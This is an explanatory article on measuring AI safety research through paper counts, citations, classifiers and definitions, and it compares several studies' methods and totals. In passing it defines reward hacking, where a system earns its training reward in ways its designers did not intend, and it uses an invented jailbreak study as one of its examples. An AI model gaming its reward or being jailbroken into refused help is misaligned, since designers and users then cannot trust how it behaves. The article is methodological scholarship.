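# Measuring AI safety research through publications, citations and text analysis

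## What the measures count and what they are meant to show

Bibliometrics is the quantitative study of publications through their counts, authors, citations and metadata. It began as a tool for librarians and historians of science, and in the late 1970s policy analysts began using it to study what publicly funded laboratories were producing. Since about 2020, several groups of researchers have applied it to AI safety. They count papers, trace who writes with whom and who cites whom, and use software to sort titles and abstracts.

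Foundations that fund research and officials who draft rules for AI mostly want to know whether AI safety research is making progress. The easiest figure to give them is the number of papers, which has risen steeply. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found 34 AI safety papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. This rise doesn't show how many problems the field has solved, because a paper adds one to the total whether it answers a question, repeats a known result on a newer model, or uncovers a difficulty nobody had noticed.

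AI safety research is, loosely, work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Researchers disagree about what it includes. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the field has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the main repositories, so anyone counting its papers must first define it.

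### The raw materials

Most studies start from a bibliographic database, a searchable index that records each publication's title, authors, date, outlet, and often its abstract and references. The choice of database affects the result. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Web of Science, Google Scholar and Scopus. Web of Science had little on such a young field. Google Scholar had a lot, including preprints, but the quality varied and the site gave the researchers few ways to explore the results. They chose Scopus as a compromise and refined their search queries there before running them on all three databases.

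Computer scientists publish much of their work in conference proceedings, which collect the papers a conference has accepted. Roytburg and Miller (2025) drew the papers for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* from two public indexes, the ACL Anthology for conferences on language processing and DBLP for the rest. DBLP has no abstracts, so they fetched those from three other services. Combining sources like this is common, but records can go missing each time two are joined.

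Preprints are papers that authors post online before peer review, or without ever seeking it. Roytburg and Miller left them out of their corpus, the set of documents they analysed, because referees have not vetted them and because many papers appear first as a preprint and then in proceedings, so they could be counted twice. There is also no complete list of relevant preprints, and collecting them by following links from one author to the next would have built into the corpus the connections that the study set out to measure.

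Juric and colleagues observe that a considerable amount of interesting AI safety work appears only as preprints or blog posts, so counts limited to peer-reviewed outlets miss it. They also note that some organisations withhold their results for security reasons. According to the documentation of ETO's *Research Almanac*, an online tool that tracks research output by topic, military and commercial researchers may never write up their work publicly. The Almanac also omits articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract, which makes its figures for China especially uncertain.

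Analysts use author affiliations, the employers that authors list on a paper, to assign papers to countries and organisations. They need a rule for crediting papers with more than one affiliation. Under ETO's rule, an article with two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan, so the national totals add up to more than the number of articles. Citations, the references from one paper to earlier ones, are the usual evidence of influence. Text analysis usually relies on titles and abstracts, which are far easier to obtain in bulk than full texts, but this misses anything that authors mention only in the body of a paper.

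### Turning records into measurements

A classifier is a program, today often a large language model, that assigns each document to a category. Silva and Oduro gave a language model the titles and abstracts of 69,290 conference papers, along with definitions of four classes, including AI safety. A keyword search would have been simpler but could have picked up unrelated papers, because "alignment" in a machine-learning abstract may refer to human values or to lining up two images.

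Analysts measure a classifier's errors by its precision, the share of selected papers that belong in the category, and its recall, the share of papers in the category that it selects. Raising one tends to lower the other, because a stricter rule excludes more relevant papers along with the irrelevant ones. Silva and Oduro made their first pass permissive to protect recall, then used a more detailed second pass to remove irrelevant papers. The first pass kept 3,172 safety papers and the second confirmed 2,182 of them, so the first pass had a precision of about 69 per cent if the second was right. Recall is harder to establish because someone has to search the rejected papers for relevant ones. Juric and colleagues adjusted their queries until 90 per cent of the results they sampled were relevant, a figure they called "purity". This is the same measure as precision, so it doesn't show how many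 relevant papers the queries missed.

Two labellers, human or machine, will agree on some papers by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) gives the formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the agreement observed and Pe the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat part of their labelling. The two models agreed on 85 per cent of papers about whether the abstract mentions harm to people, with a kappa of 0.70. They also agreed on 85 per cent about whether safety or ethics was a central aim of the paper, but kappa was only 0.46. Most papers were labelled yes on the second question, so two labellers who nearly always answered yes would often agree even without reading the papers. The formula implies that the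 agreement expected by chance was about 50 per cent for the first question and 72 per cent for the second. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to lopsided categories, is 0.79 for the second question, so the choice of correction also matters.

Unlike a classifier, which needs its categories in advance, a topic model finds groups of words or documents that tend to go together, and an analyst then names each group. For example, an analyst would probably name a group rich in "reward", "preference" and "feedback" after training on human feedback. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. Analysts can use embeddings to measure the distance between two papers or track how a field changes from year to year. But closeness mostly reflects subject matter, so an abstract reporting that a safeguard works can lie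 right beside one reporting that it fails.

Other methods use links between papers or researchers instead of the text. A citation network links each paper to the papers it cites, and a co-authorship network links researchers who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship to study how separately researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work, because they considered a joint paper direct evidence of collaboration and citations a noisy sign of how readers received a work.

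A co-authorship network can look divided by chance. If three-quarters of all authors belong to one camp, most links will fall inside that camp even when people choose their co-authors at random. A null model is a randomised version of the data that shows what value a measure would have if there were no real pattern. Roytburg and Miller used two null models. In the first, they kept the network as it was and assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. In the second, they kept the number of links each researcher had but randomised who was linked to whom. They ran each model a thousand times and checked how often the random versions were as divided as the real network.

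### Activity, influence, agreement, uncertainty and progress

All of these methods describe a literature, but the people who commission the studies usually hope to learn about something beyond it, which may be any of five things.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The amount of research | Numbers of papers and active researchers |
| Influence | The effect of research on other people's work | Citations, reuse of methods, use in policy |
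| Agreement | How far researchers hold the same view on a question | Surveys, the conclusions of papers |
| Uncertainty | How widely a well-informed person's beliefs spread over the possible answers | Experiments that tell the possible answers apart, forecasts |
| Progress | Questions answered or risks reduced because of the research | Tests of the answers, fewer or milder failures in use |

Activity, influence and agreement can all increase without progress on the main question, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers want to know whether a lie detector that reads a language model's internal activity will still work on models much more capable than the ones they built it on. They publish 40 papers on such detectors in 2023 and 120 in 2026, so activity has tripled. One early paper has 500 citations and two companies use its method, so it has been influential. Agreement has also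 grown, with the share of surveyed specialists who expect the detectors to carry over to stronger models rising from 50 to 80 per cent, partly because the doubters have moved to other topics. But every team tested models of similar ability, and nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question. Someone who read all the papers would have little reason to be surer of the answer in 2026 than in 2023, so uncertainty has barely changed.

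Suppose that in 2027 one team runs the missing experiment and the detectors fail. Specialists abandon the topic and output drops to 15 papers, even though this is the year when the field learned the most. Or suppose that the team instead finds a flaw in all the earlier tests. Uncertainty should then rise, although the field has learned something useful. Even a firm answer does not change the risk until developers act on it.

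Martin (1996) drew some of these distinctions in *The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research*, which looked back on a project that assessed large British research centres. Martin separated activity, production and progress. "Activity" refers to the inputs to research, such as staff, money and equipment. "Production" refers to the results, and is closer to what the table above calls activity. "Progress" is the substantive contribution to knowledge. For Martin, paper counts are a reasonable measure of production but only a partial indicator of progress, because they also depend on publishing habits and on how much weight employers give to publications in promotions. An analyst cannot assume that these other factors are small, or that they cancel out in a large sample.

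Martin similarly distinguishes the impact of research, which citations partly indicate, from its quality and importance. Quality is how well the authors did the research, importance is the influence it would have if scientists communicated perfectly, and impact is the influence it actually has. Citations are an imperfect indicator of impact because well-known authors attract more of them for work of equal quality, and a mistaken paper can draw many by provoking others to respond. Martin's remedy was to compare only similar laboratories and to combine several partial indicators with interviews of many scientists in the same field.

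The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) argues that citations can show that a paper moved its field, but not whether it moved the field in the right direction. Judging whether a paper contributed requires comparing what it claims, or which problem it solves, with what the community knew at the time. Publication and citation counts leave out this content. The argument predates the language models that made it practical to process abstracts by the tens of thousands. A classifier can now recover part of the missing content, but mostly the paper's subject. Whether the paper solved its problem depends on whether the result is true, and an abstract gives only the authors' own account of that.

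### Two early counts

Juric and colleagues collected their data in January 2020, using separate queries for eleven areas that ranged from AI ethics to reward hacking, in which a system earns its training reward in a way its designers did not intend. They covered publications from 1985 to 2019 and reported that research had increased markedly since 2015 and that most of the technical problems were still open. Their counts could establish only the increase. To conclude that most problems were still open, they drew on survey articles and their own judgement, and they acknowledged that they had not read all the papers they counted.

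Riedel and Deibel (2020) posted their hand-sorted *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* in December of that year. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors assess the organisations working on its safety, and to give later projects a bibliography to build on. The core set, which they aimed to make nearly complete, has about 360 journal articles, conference papers, manuscripts, books and similar items. These date from 2016 to 2020 and come from 17 organisations that focus at least partly on safety, including DeepMind and OpenAI. The database also has another 570 or so items, such as older papers and blog posts, for which they made no claim to completeness.

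Riedel and Deibel divided the items into technical safety, which concerns the design and understanding of the systems themselves, and meta safety, which covers forecasting, governance and strategy. Their core set held 73 technical papers for 2019 but only 50 for 2020, a drop they could not explain. The drop appeared at many organisations, including the largest contributors, but not in meta safety.

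They considered the pandemic as a cause because most of the missing papers were conference papers, but the number of meta-safety conference papers had risen. They also considered that organisations are slow to hear about their own researchers' latest work and that review articles cannot list papers published after them, but these delays should have reduced the counts in both categories. Their dating rule made the shortfall harder to explain. They assigned each preprint to the year of its formal publication, which should have raised the count for the most recent year. For example, one paper on decision theory had circulated since at least 2017 but counted for 2020.

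The fall in the core set may partly reflect where Riedel and Deibel drew its boundary. Across all organisations, the database held 92 technical papers for 2019 and 82 for 2020, a fall of 10, compared with 23 in the core set. Technical papers from outside the 17 core organisations therefore rose from 19 to 32, although Riedel and Deibel had covered those less thoroughly. Adding blog posts turned the fall into a rise. The data are not enough to tell whether researchers did less technical work in 2020 or did as much and put it elsewhere. Riedel and Deibel declined to draw a trend and gave up the idea of comparing changes in each organisation's output over time.

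Riedel and Deibel warned that "the drawbacks to quantifying research output by counting papers or citations are massive." At best, they wrote, citations measure how much people discuss a paper, which doesn't show how important it is, just as the most discussed topics on Twitter are not the most important ones. By then, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the 17 organisations, no longer published its research by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only items for 2020 were papers that had first appeared as preprints years before, so a donor who relied on the count could have wrongly concluded that it was doing little research.

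A researcher commenting under the post pointed out that the database included AugMix, a 2019 paper on making image classifiers more robust, but omitted a paper on a closely related subject by the same first author, published the same year and with four times the citations. The commenter said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. Riedel conceded that the collection favoured safety organisations over unaffiliated researchers, but thought both papers borderline, since their authors would probably have written them even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. The commenter objected that the same test would exclude most of the DeepMind papers already in the database. Riedel was open to including influential papers on looser grounds but, as a self-described layman, could not tell from the abstracts which ones specialists valued. Raw citation counts would not have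 helped, because they do not separate citations by safety researchers from other citations.

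## Deciding which papers are AI safety research

Reasonable definitions of AI safety research can give very different paper counts. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller for 4,317 conference papers that appeared in both datasets. Roytburg and Miller had labelled 1,882 of these papers as safety research, while about 680 qualified under Silva and Oduro's definition.

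### Four definitions

ETO deliberately made its definition broad. To qualify, a paper must deal mainly with how to make AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world use while causing as little unwanted harm as possible. Qualifying topics include robustness to unusual or malicious inputs, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, monitoring and testing, and governance or user training that affects how a system performs. The definition excludes research agendas, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, studies of AI research itself, and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. The harm must follow directly from what a deployed system does, so an article on whether widespread AI might destabilise governments would not count. Because developers often don't state what they intend a system to do, ETO's analysts assume that they don't intend anything a reasonable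 outsider would condemn, such as a self-driving car killing someone.

Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it was directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI (TAI) turn out well and its contents helped with that challenge. They excluded papers that would probably have been written anyway. Riedel later explained that "motivation" meant whether the topic was unusually likely to lead to results on TAI safety, not the authors' private feelings. The pair wanted to include every paper openly about TAI safety and exclude the far larger number that were merely relevant to it. They also didn't want to penalise researchers who avoid mentioning TAI because their institutions would find it too strange, so the labeller sometimes has to infer a motivation that the paper doesn't state.

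Under this test, a topic can drop out of the count because it has become popular. The researcher who commented on the database gave the example of verification, which means mathematically proving that a neural network stays within set bounds. The commenter argued that if a small group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on verification and attracted little academic interest, its papers would have met the test. Instead, a few promising early papers drew many academics to the topic, so work on verification now looked like something people would do anyway. Riedel replied that the institute's hypothetical papers should not have qualified either.

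Silva and Oduro restricted their safety class to research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They took this definition from leading AI developers' published safety frameworks and the field's own research agendas. It is narrower than the scope of the *International AI Safety Report*, which also covers malfunctions and risks to society as a whole. Research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, goes into an ethics class, and research on the robustness and explanation of narrower systems goes into a reliability class. They used more detailed rules for common cases. For example, research on how models work internally counts as safety if it gives general insight, even if it studies a toy model, but research on explanations meant for people affected by a decision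 counts as ethics.

To classify papers by vocabulary, Roytburg and Miller drew 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of the two fields and had two graduate researchers review the lists. The safety terms included "corrigibility", "reward hacking", "interpretability" and the generic "testing". Papers that matched only safety terms were labeled "pure safety", those that matched only ethics terms "pure ethics", and the rest "mixed". They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, defining safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended.

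Applying these rules to five invented papers shows where they differ:

- An adversarial attack changes a photograph so slightly that people don't notice, but an image classifier mislabels it.
- A fairness audit measures whether a hiring tool scores women lower than equally qualified men.
- A jailbreak study finds prompts that get a chatbot to give help its developers trained it to refuse.
- A theorem on corrigibility proves when an AI system would let its operators correct it or shut it down.
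- A survey asks AI researchers how likely they think it is that advanced AI will escape human control.

| Paper | ETO | Riedel and Deibel | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | Safety | Excluded | Reliability | Safety, if a listed term appears |
| Fairness audit | Safety | Excluded | Ethics | Ethics |
| Jailbreak study | Safety | Depends on the motivation | Safety | Safety |
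| Corrigibility theorem | Probably safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Survey of researchers | Excluded | Safety | Probably safety | Unclear |

Only the theorem is likely to count as safety under all four rules, and even that is slightly doubtful under ETO's, which make abstract contributions less likely to qualify. The survey is the hardest to classify. ETO explicitly excludes polls of researchers, whereas Riedel and Deibel include forecasting and Silva and Oduro have a safety category for forecasting. Roytburg and Miller's instructions exclude a "survey" that makes no new contribution to safety or ethics. They probably meant literature reviews, but a language model might also apply the instruction to a poll. The survey also shows that a narrow definition can include papers that a broader one excludes. Silva and Oduro would probably accept it although ETO rejects it, so an analyst could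 not get their count by removing topics from ETO's.

### From a definition to a label

Keyword search is the simplest way to apply a rule to thousands of papers. Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword lists on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The safety terms found 91 per cent of the safety papers, and the ethics terms found 80 per cent of the ethics papers. These figures are probably too favourable, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the terms. The safety terms also wrongly selected 41 per cent of irrelevant papers, and the ethics terms 56 per cent.

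Those rates are hard to reconcile with the main search. If 41 per cent of unrelated papers matched a safety term, about 6,000 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers should have passed the keyword step, but only 1,970 did. This may be because Roytburg and Miller counted ethics papers that matched a safety term as false positives. The keyword step also kept 13 per cent of the papers from NeurIPS but only 6 per cent of those from ICLR and ICML, two other general machine-learning conferences. Differences in subject matter seem unlikely to explain that whole gap.

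Because the keyword search returned false positives, Roytburg and Miller added the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It read the titles and abstracts of the papers that had passed the search, in batches of eight, and judged whether safety or ethics was the main topic. This cut the corpus from 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, but this seems to be raw agreement with no correction for chance, because they also report that the annotators agreed on 111 of the 120 papers, which is exactly 0.925. If the labels were evenly split, kappa would be 0.85, which is still high. The check could not reveal relevant papers that the keywords had missed, because every paper in it had already matched a keyword.

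ETO had to sort a much larger collection, its Merged Academic Corpus of more than 280 million scholarly articles. It used weak supervision, a method that trains a classifier on labels from many rough rules instead of relying only on human labels. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus describes the steps:

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as AI safety or not. They added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles.
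2. They developed 83 labelling rules. Of these, 69 look for particular words, patterns or dates, and 14 check whether an article belongs to a cluster of similar articles. Each rule had to reach a precision of at least 74 per cent on a development set.
3. Software combined the rules' outputs into a provisional label for each article. An average article triggered about five rules, and the rules sometimes conflicted.
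4. The team trained a statistical model on the provisional labels, tested it on articles it had set aside, and ran it on the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

This method let ETO train the classifier on thousands of articles that nobody had labelled, but a mistake shared by several rules can pass into the model. In testing, the classifier had a precision of 73.1 per cent and a recall of 79.8 per cent. For every 100 true safety articles, it would therefore select about 80 of them and 29 articles that didn't belong. The total of 109 would be close to the true count, even though more than a quarter of the selected articles were wrong.

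An article must also pass ETO's separate test of whether it is about AI. The team trained the classifiers for this test on the subject tags that authors choose when they post preprints. *AI on AI* (2024) compared a classifier trained on such tags with one trained on a chatbot's labels. The one trained on the chatbot's labels had an accuracy of 82 per cent on papers from 13 leading AI conferences, nine percentage points higher than the one trained on tags. The choice of training labels therefore affects which articles reach the safety classifier.

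Silva and Oduro classified papers using only their written definitions, without keywords or a training set. In the first of two passes through the 69,290 papers, they instructed their language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to label unclear cases as safety or ethics rather than reliability or general machine learning, because the second pass could remove an irrelevant paper but could not recover one that the first had missed. The first pass produced the 3,172 safety candidates and another 5,202 for ethics.

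A newer version of the model then read only the candidates, using a prompt of about 4,100 words that included worked examples of difficult cases. It scored how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for an aim equal to the paper's others, and 3 for the main aim. Removing the papers that scored 1 left 2,182 safety papers. Silva and Oduro call this the motivation gate, but unlike Riedel and Deibel's test, it doesn't depend on whether the authors would have written the paper anyway. Running the long prompt on the candidates alone cut costs by about 81 per cent. The second stage could record that a candidate was in the wrong class but could not move it, so an ethics paper wrongly screened as safety was either kept in that class or removed from the study.

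### How far to trust the labels

A second language model, Gemma 4 26B, checked Silva and Oduro's labels on samples of papers. It agreed with the first model 98 per cent of the time on whether to keep a paper at screening, with a kappa of 0.89. Agreement was weaker at the motivation gate, with a kappa of 0.46.

Lopsided labels pull kappa below raw agreement at the gate, but they cannot explain why kappa is lower there than at screening, where the labels were even more lopsided. Both models rejected most papers at screening, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 82 per cent, compared with 72 per cent at the gate. The models achieved 16 of the remaining 18 percentage points at screening but only 13 of the remaining 28 at the gate, which is the harder task. It is easy to tell a jailbreak study from a paper on image compression, but careful readers could disagree about whether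 safety is an equal aim of a paper on model training or just a side note.

One of the authors then read every paper on which the models disagreed. The author agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases at the gate, but in only 12 of 30 at screening. In the other 18 screening cases, the original model had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, as expected from a deliberately permissive screen.

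The author found no paper that the original model had wrongly rejected, but this is weak evidence about recall. The author did not review papers that both models rejected, and the sample included only 200 rejected papers. If 1 per cent of all rejected papers belonged in the study, a sample of 200 would contain none of them about one time in seven. Since 60,916 papers were rejected in total, more than 600 would then be missing from the study.

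Agreement between two models also doesn't guarantee that a third would agree. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five language models compare AI safety policy documents using the same categories and prompts. The choice of model substantially affected the similarity scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' scores differed from those of three human experts by one to two points on average. But scoring how similar two policies are is probably harder than sorting abstracts. Silva and Oduro's second model would have kept 12.5 per cent of papers at screening, almost the same as the original model's 12.1 per cent.

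People find the boundary difficult too. When other researchers at ETO's parent centre independently labelled 256 of the articles, only 75 per cent of their labels matched the first ones. Riedel and Deibel's test seems especially hard for outsiders to apply. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) used the database's labels for one of its eleven text-classification tasks. Performance was measured with F1, which combines precision and recall in a score from 0 to 1. Given 50 labelled examples, crowd workers scored 0.609 and GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, scored 0.656. Giving every paper the more common label would have scored 0.344. Crowd workers beat GPT-3 on average across the eleven tasks, but not on this one. Today's models are far stronger, but the crowd workers' result suggests that the test requires knowledge of the field.

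The comparison between Silva and Oduro and Roytburg and Miller shows how much the definition matters when two teams label the same papers. The table shows where papers with each of Roytburg and Miller's labels ended up in Silva and Oduro's screening:

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
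| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two teams largely agree about which papers are ethics research but disagree about which are safety research. Silva and Oduro attribute this to Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety, which includes robustness, uncertainty estimation and all explainability. The broader definition explains the 31 per cent of safety papers that were classed as reliability, but not the 32 per cent that were classed as general machine learning, which would be left out even if an analyst merged the safety and reliability classes.

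Silva and Oduro say that many of the disputed papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. In reinforcement learning, for example, "conservative" can describe cautious estimates of future reward. If Silva and Oduro are right, Roytburg and Miller's filter let through hundreds of irrelevant papers despite its high agreement with the annotators. Or Silva and Oduro's screen may have rejected some papers that belonged. Independent readers would have to label the disputed papers to settle the question.

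The disagreement is also concentrated at general conferences, which matter most for counting safety research. At FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, 97 per cent of the matched papers fell into Silva and Oduro's ethics or safety classes, compared with only 37 per cent at NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference. Nearly all the safety papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed come from general machine-learning and language-processing conferences rather than specialist ones like FAccT.

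### What titles and abstracts leave out

All of these machine classifiers rely on titles and abstracts, but 51 per cent of the articles in ETO's corpus, across all disciplines, have no abstract. Roytburg and Miller looked up missing abstracts and found about 98 per cent of them, but about 800 NeurIPS papers still lacked one and could enter their corpus only if a keyword appeared in the title.

An abstract may also give little sign of why the research matters for safety. Suppose a paper introduces a better way to estimate a model's uncertainty, and only its final section explains how this could help people supervise advanced AI. A classifier that reads only the abstract will probably put the paper in reliability or general machine learning. It could also wrongly count a paper as safety research if the abstract opens with a sentence about safe AI but the experiments have little to do with it.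 If authors become more willing to mention safety in their abstracts, the count of safety papers will rise even if their research stays the same.

Classifiers can also miss what an abstract only implies. Silva and Oduro found that their model missed abstracts that referred to Black people indirectly, for example as "dark-skinned patients". They therefore treat their count of 77 papers that name Black communities as a minimum, and they plan to relabel a sample using the full texts. Using full texts would create a different problem, because many papers mention a possible harm in passing. Under ETO's rule, a short impact assessment does not make an otherwise irrelevant article count as safety research.

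### Small error rates in a large corpus

Safety papers are a small minority of AI research, so even a low false-positive rate can distort the count. Suppose that a corpus contains 50,000 papers, of which 2 per cent, or 1,000, are truly about safety. A classifier finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly includes 1 per cent of the others. If N is the size of the corpus, T the true number of safety papers, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

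reported count = r × T + f × (N − T)

The classifier finds 900 of the 1,000 safety papers but also selects 490 of the other 49,000, for a total of 1,390. That total is 39 per cent too high, and more than a third of the selected papers are not safety research, even though the classifier correctly excludes 99 per cent of the irrelevant papers.

If the true share doubles to 4 per cent while the corpus stays the same size, the classifier finds 1,800 of the 2,000 safety papers and wrongly includes 480 others, for a total of 2,280. The true number has risen by 100 per cent but the reported number by only 64 per cent, because the number of false positives stays roughly constant.

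A change in the error rate can produce the opposite distortion. If more authors use words such as "alignment" in unrelated senses and the false-positive rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the classifier will label 1,880 papers as safety research instead of 1,390. This would be an apparent increase of 35 per cent, even if the number of safety papers had not changed.

An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the total by solving the equation for T:

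T = (reported count − f × N) / (r − f)

For a reported count of 1,390, this gives the right answer of 1,000. But the result depends heavily on f, the false-positive rate. If the analyst believes the rate is 0.5 per cent, the corrected figure is about 1,270, and at 1.5 per cent it is about 720. In a sample of 400 irrelevant papers, these rates would produce about two and six errors respectively, so a check of that size would not reliably distinguish them.

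The same problem affects ETO's classifier. Its published scores imply that about three in ten articles in the test set were safety papers, whereas ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the share across AI research at about 2 per cent. The scores also imply that the classifier wrongly selected about 13 per cent of the irrelevant test articles. If it had done so across the whole corpus, it would have labelled far more than 2 per cent of AI research as safety. Ordinary AI articles are presumably easier to reject than those in the test set, some of which ETO had gathered from safety-related conferences and workshops. But if the classifier wrongly selected even 1 per cent of ordinary AI articles, about half of the articles it labelled as safety would be mistakes. ETO acknowledges that there are false positives and describes its totals as estimates.

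### Whether social harm belongs in the count

Better classifiers would not settle whether a study of racial discrimination by an AI system is safety research. Silva and Oduro used the narrow definition to criticise it. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as representing all of humanity. They argue that AI safety researchers see a harm as a catastrophe or as mere bias depending on who suffers it, not how severe it is.

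They argue that this definition has practical effects. Most leading developers' safety frameworks set no threshold at which discriminatory harm would trigger safeguards, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination. The frameworks influence which tests developers build, and the tests influence which research gets funded and published. A harm outside the definition may therefore receive less attention at each step.

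Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11 per cent mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Part of this difference comes from the sorting rules, which usually classify papers on social bias as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three measures that they consider independent of the class labels: how often safety papers discuss race, where race-focused papers appear, and which vocabulary they use.

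How often race comes up in safety papers is not really independent evidence, because the classification rules had already moved most papers on racial bias out of the safety class. Vocabulary is stronger evidence because it reflects how the researchers themselves wrote about the harm. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the racial harm even partly in the language of safety. This doesn't show whether the researchers would object to calling it a safety problem.

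Some of the harms come from safety measures themselves. Silva and Oduro point to papers, presented as ethics research, which found that toxicity filters, detoxification methods and alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A safety measure that harms some of the people it should protect has failed at its task, so it is hard to treat these findings as separate from safety research. Under ETO's definition, such papers would normally count as safety research because they concern unwanted bias in AI systems.

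The argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one can hide the work some readers most want to find. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled their database partly for donors, observed that borderline papers, such as those on self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate citation rankings. ETO warns readers concerned mainly with longer-term risks that its figures may describe different research from what they have in mind.

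Silva and Oduro's own results support this concern. Only 28 papers in their narrow class, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about controlling untrusted AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. If their ethics papers also counted as safety, the share would fall to 0.4 per cent, and a reader who saw only the total could easily believe that thousands of papers addressed catastrophic risk. Similarly, Silva and Oduro kept general reliability research separate so that ordinary improvements in performance would not be mistaken for progress on safety.

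A dispute over priorities underlies the dispute over labels. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that speculation about extinction diverts money and talent from harms that marginalised people already suffer, and a "scoping argument" that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too general for engineers to act on. Neither argument determines which papers a count should include. Someone could believe that discrimination deserves more funding than catastrophic risk and still want research on the two counted separately.

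Separate figures would answer much of the objection to a broad class, because the work on catastrophic risk would remain visible. They would not fully satisfy Silva and Oduro, who are also concerned about which research gets called "safety" and receives the money and political attention that come with the name. Silva and Oduro do not simply want research on race moved into the existing safety class, and they worry that readers will take their findings as a case for absorbing it on the field's current terms. They plan to release their labels so that others can combine the classes differently. A funder interested in loss of control could then count only the relevant safety papers, while a regulator concerned with systems already in use could add the ethics and reliability papers.

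## How much AI safety research is published

Estimates of the number of AI safety papers range from a few hundred to more than 50,000. The largest come from ETO, which uses a broad definition and covers journals, conference proceedings and preprints. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the total at about 30,000 English-language articles for 2017 to 2022. A year later, ETO counted about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, with annual output rising by 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023. ETO's Research Almanac now covers 2019 to 2024 and lists 11,829 articles with American authors. These are 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether.

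Counts at selective conferences are much smaller but have grown faster. Using a definition limited to highly capable systems, Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers at their ten conferences in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers. A language model using a similar definition on papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS alone labelled 9 of 2,701 as safety research in 2019 and 999 of 11,979, or 8.3 per cent, in 2026. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which takes place in December.

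These two conference counts are close for 2025, at 6.4 and 6.1 per cent. This is only modest confirmation, because both used DeepSeek models and sorted papers into almost the same four classes.

In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. They analysed 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025, including 38 from 2020 and 198 from 2024. Silva and Oduro found almost three times as many papers for 2024 at only ten conferences, partly because a safety paper, such as one on jailbreaks, may not contain either phrase. Azmi and colleagues also describe the 608 as the most cited publications. If they discarded less-cited ones, their data would understate recent growth, because new papers have had little time to be cited.

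| Count | Corpus | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language articles of all kinds, 2018–2023 | Broad, including bias and explainability | About 45,000, or 2% of AI research |
| ETO's Almanac | The same, 2019–2024 | The same | About 56,000 |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Narrow | 34 (0.5%) rising to 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Three machine-learning conferences | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Narrow | 9 (0.3%) rising to 999 (8.3%) |
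| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus, 1995–June 2025 | Contains one of two phrases | 608 documents |

The 2020 count by Juric and colleagues cannot extend any of these series backwards. Their queries matched thousands of papers, and the largest numbers of technical articles came from *Expert Systems with Applications* and *IEEE Access*, journals that publish a lot of applied work that has little to do with advanced AI. In their data, the number of AI ethics papers had grown steadily since 2003, while there were hardly any AI policy papers before 2018. They warned that the growing number of places to publish could bias their trends.

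### Why 2, 6.4 and 8.3 per cent can all be right

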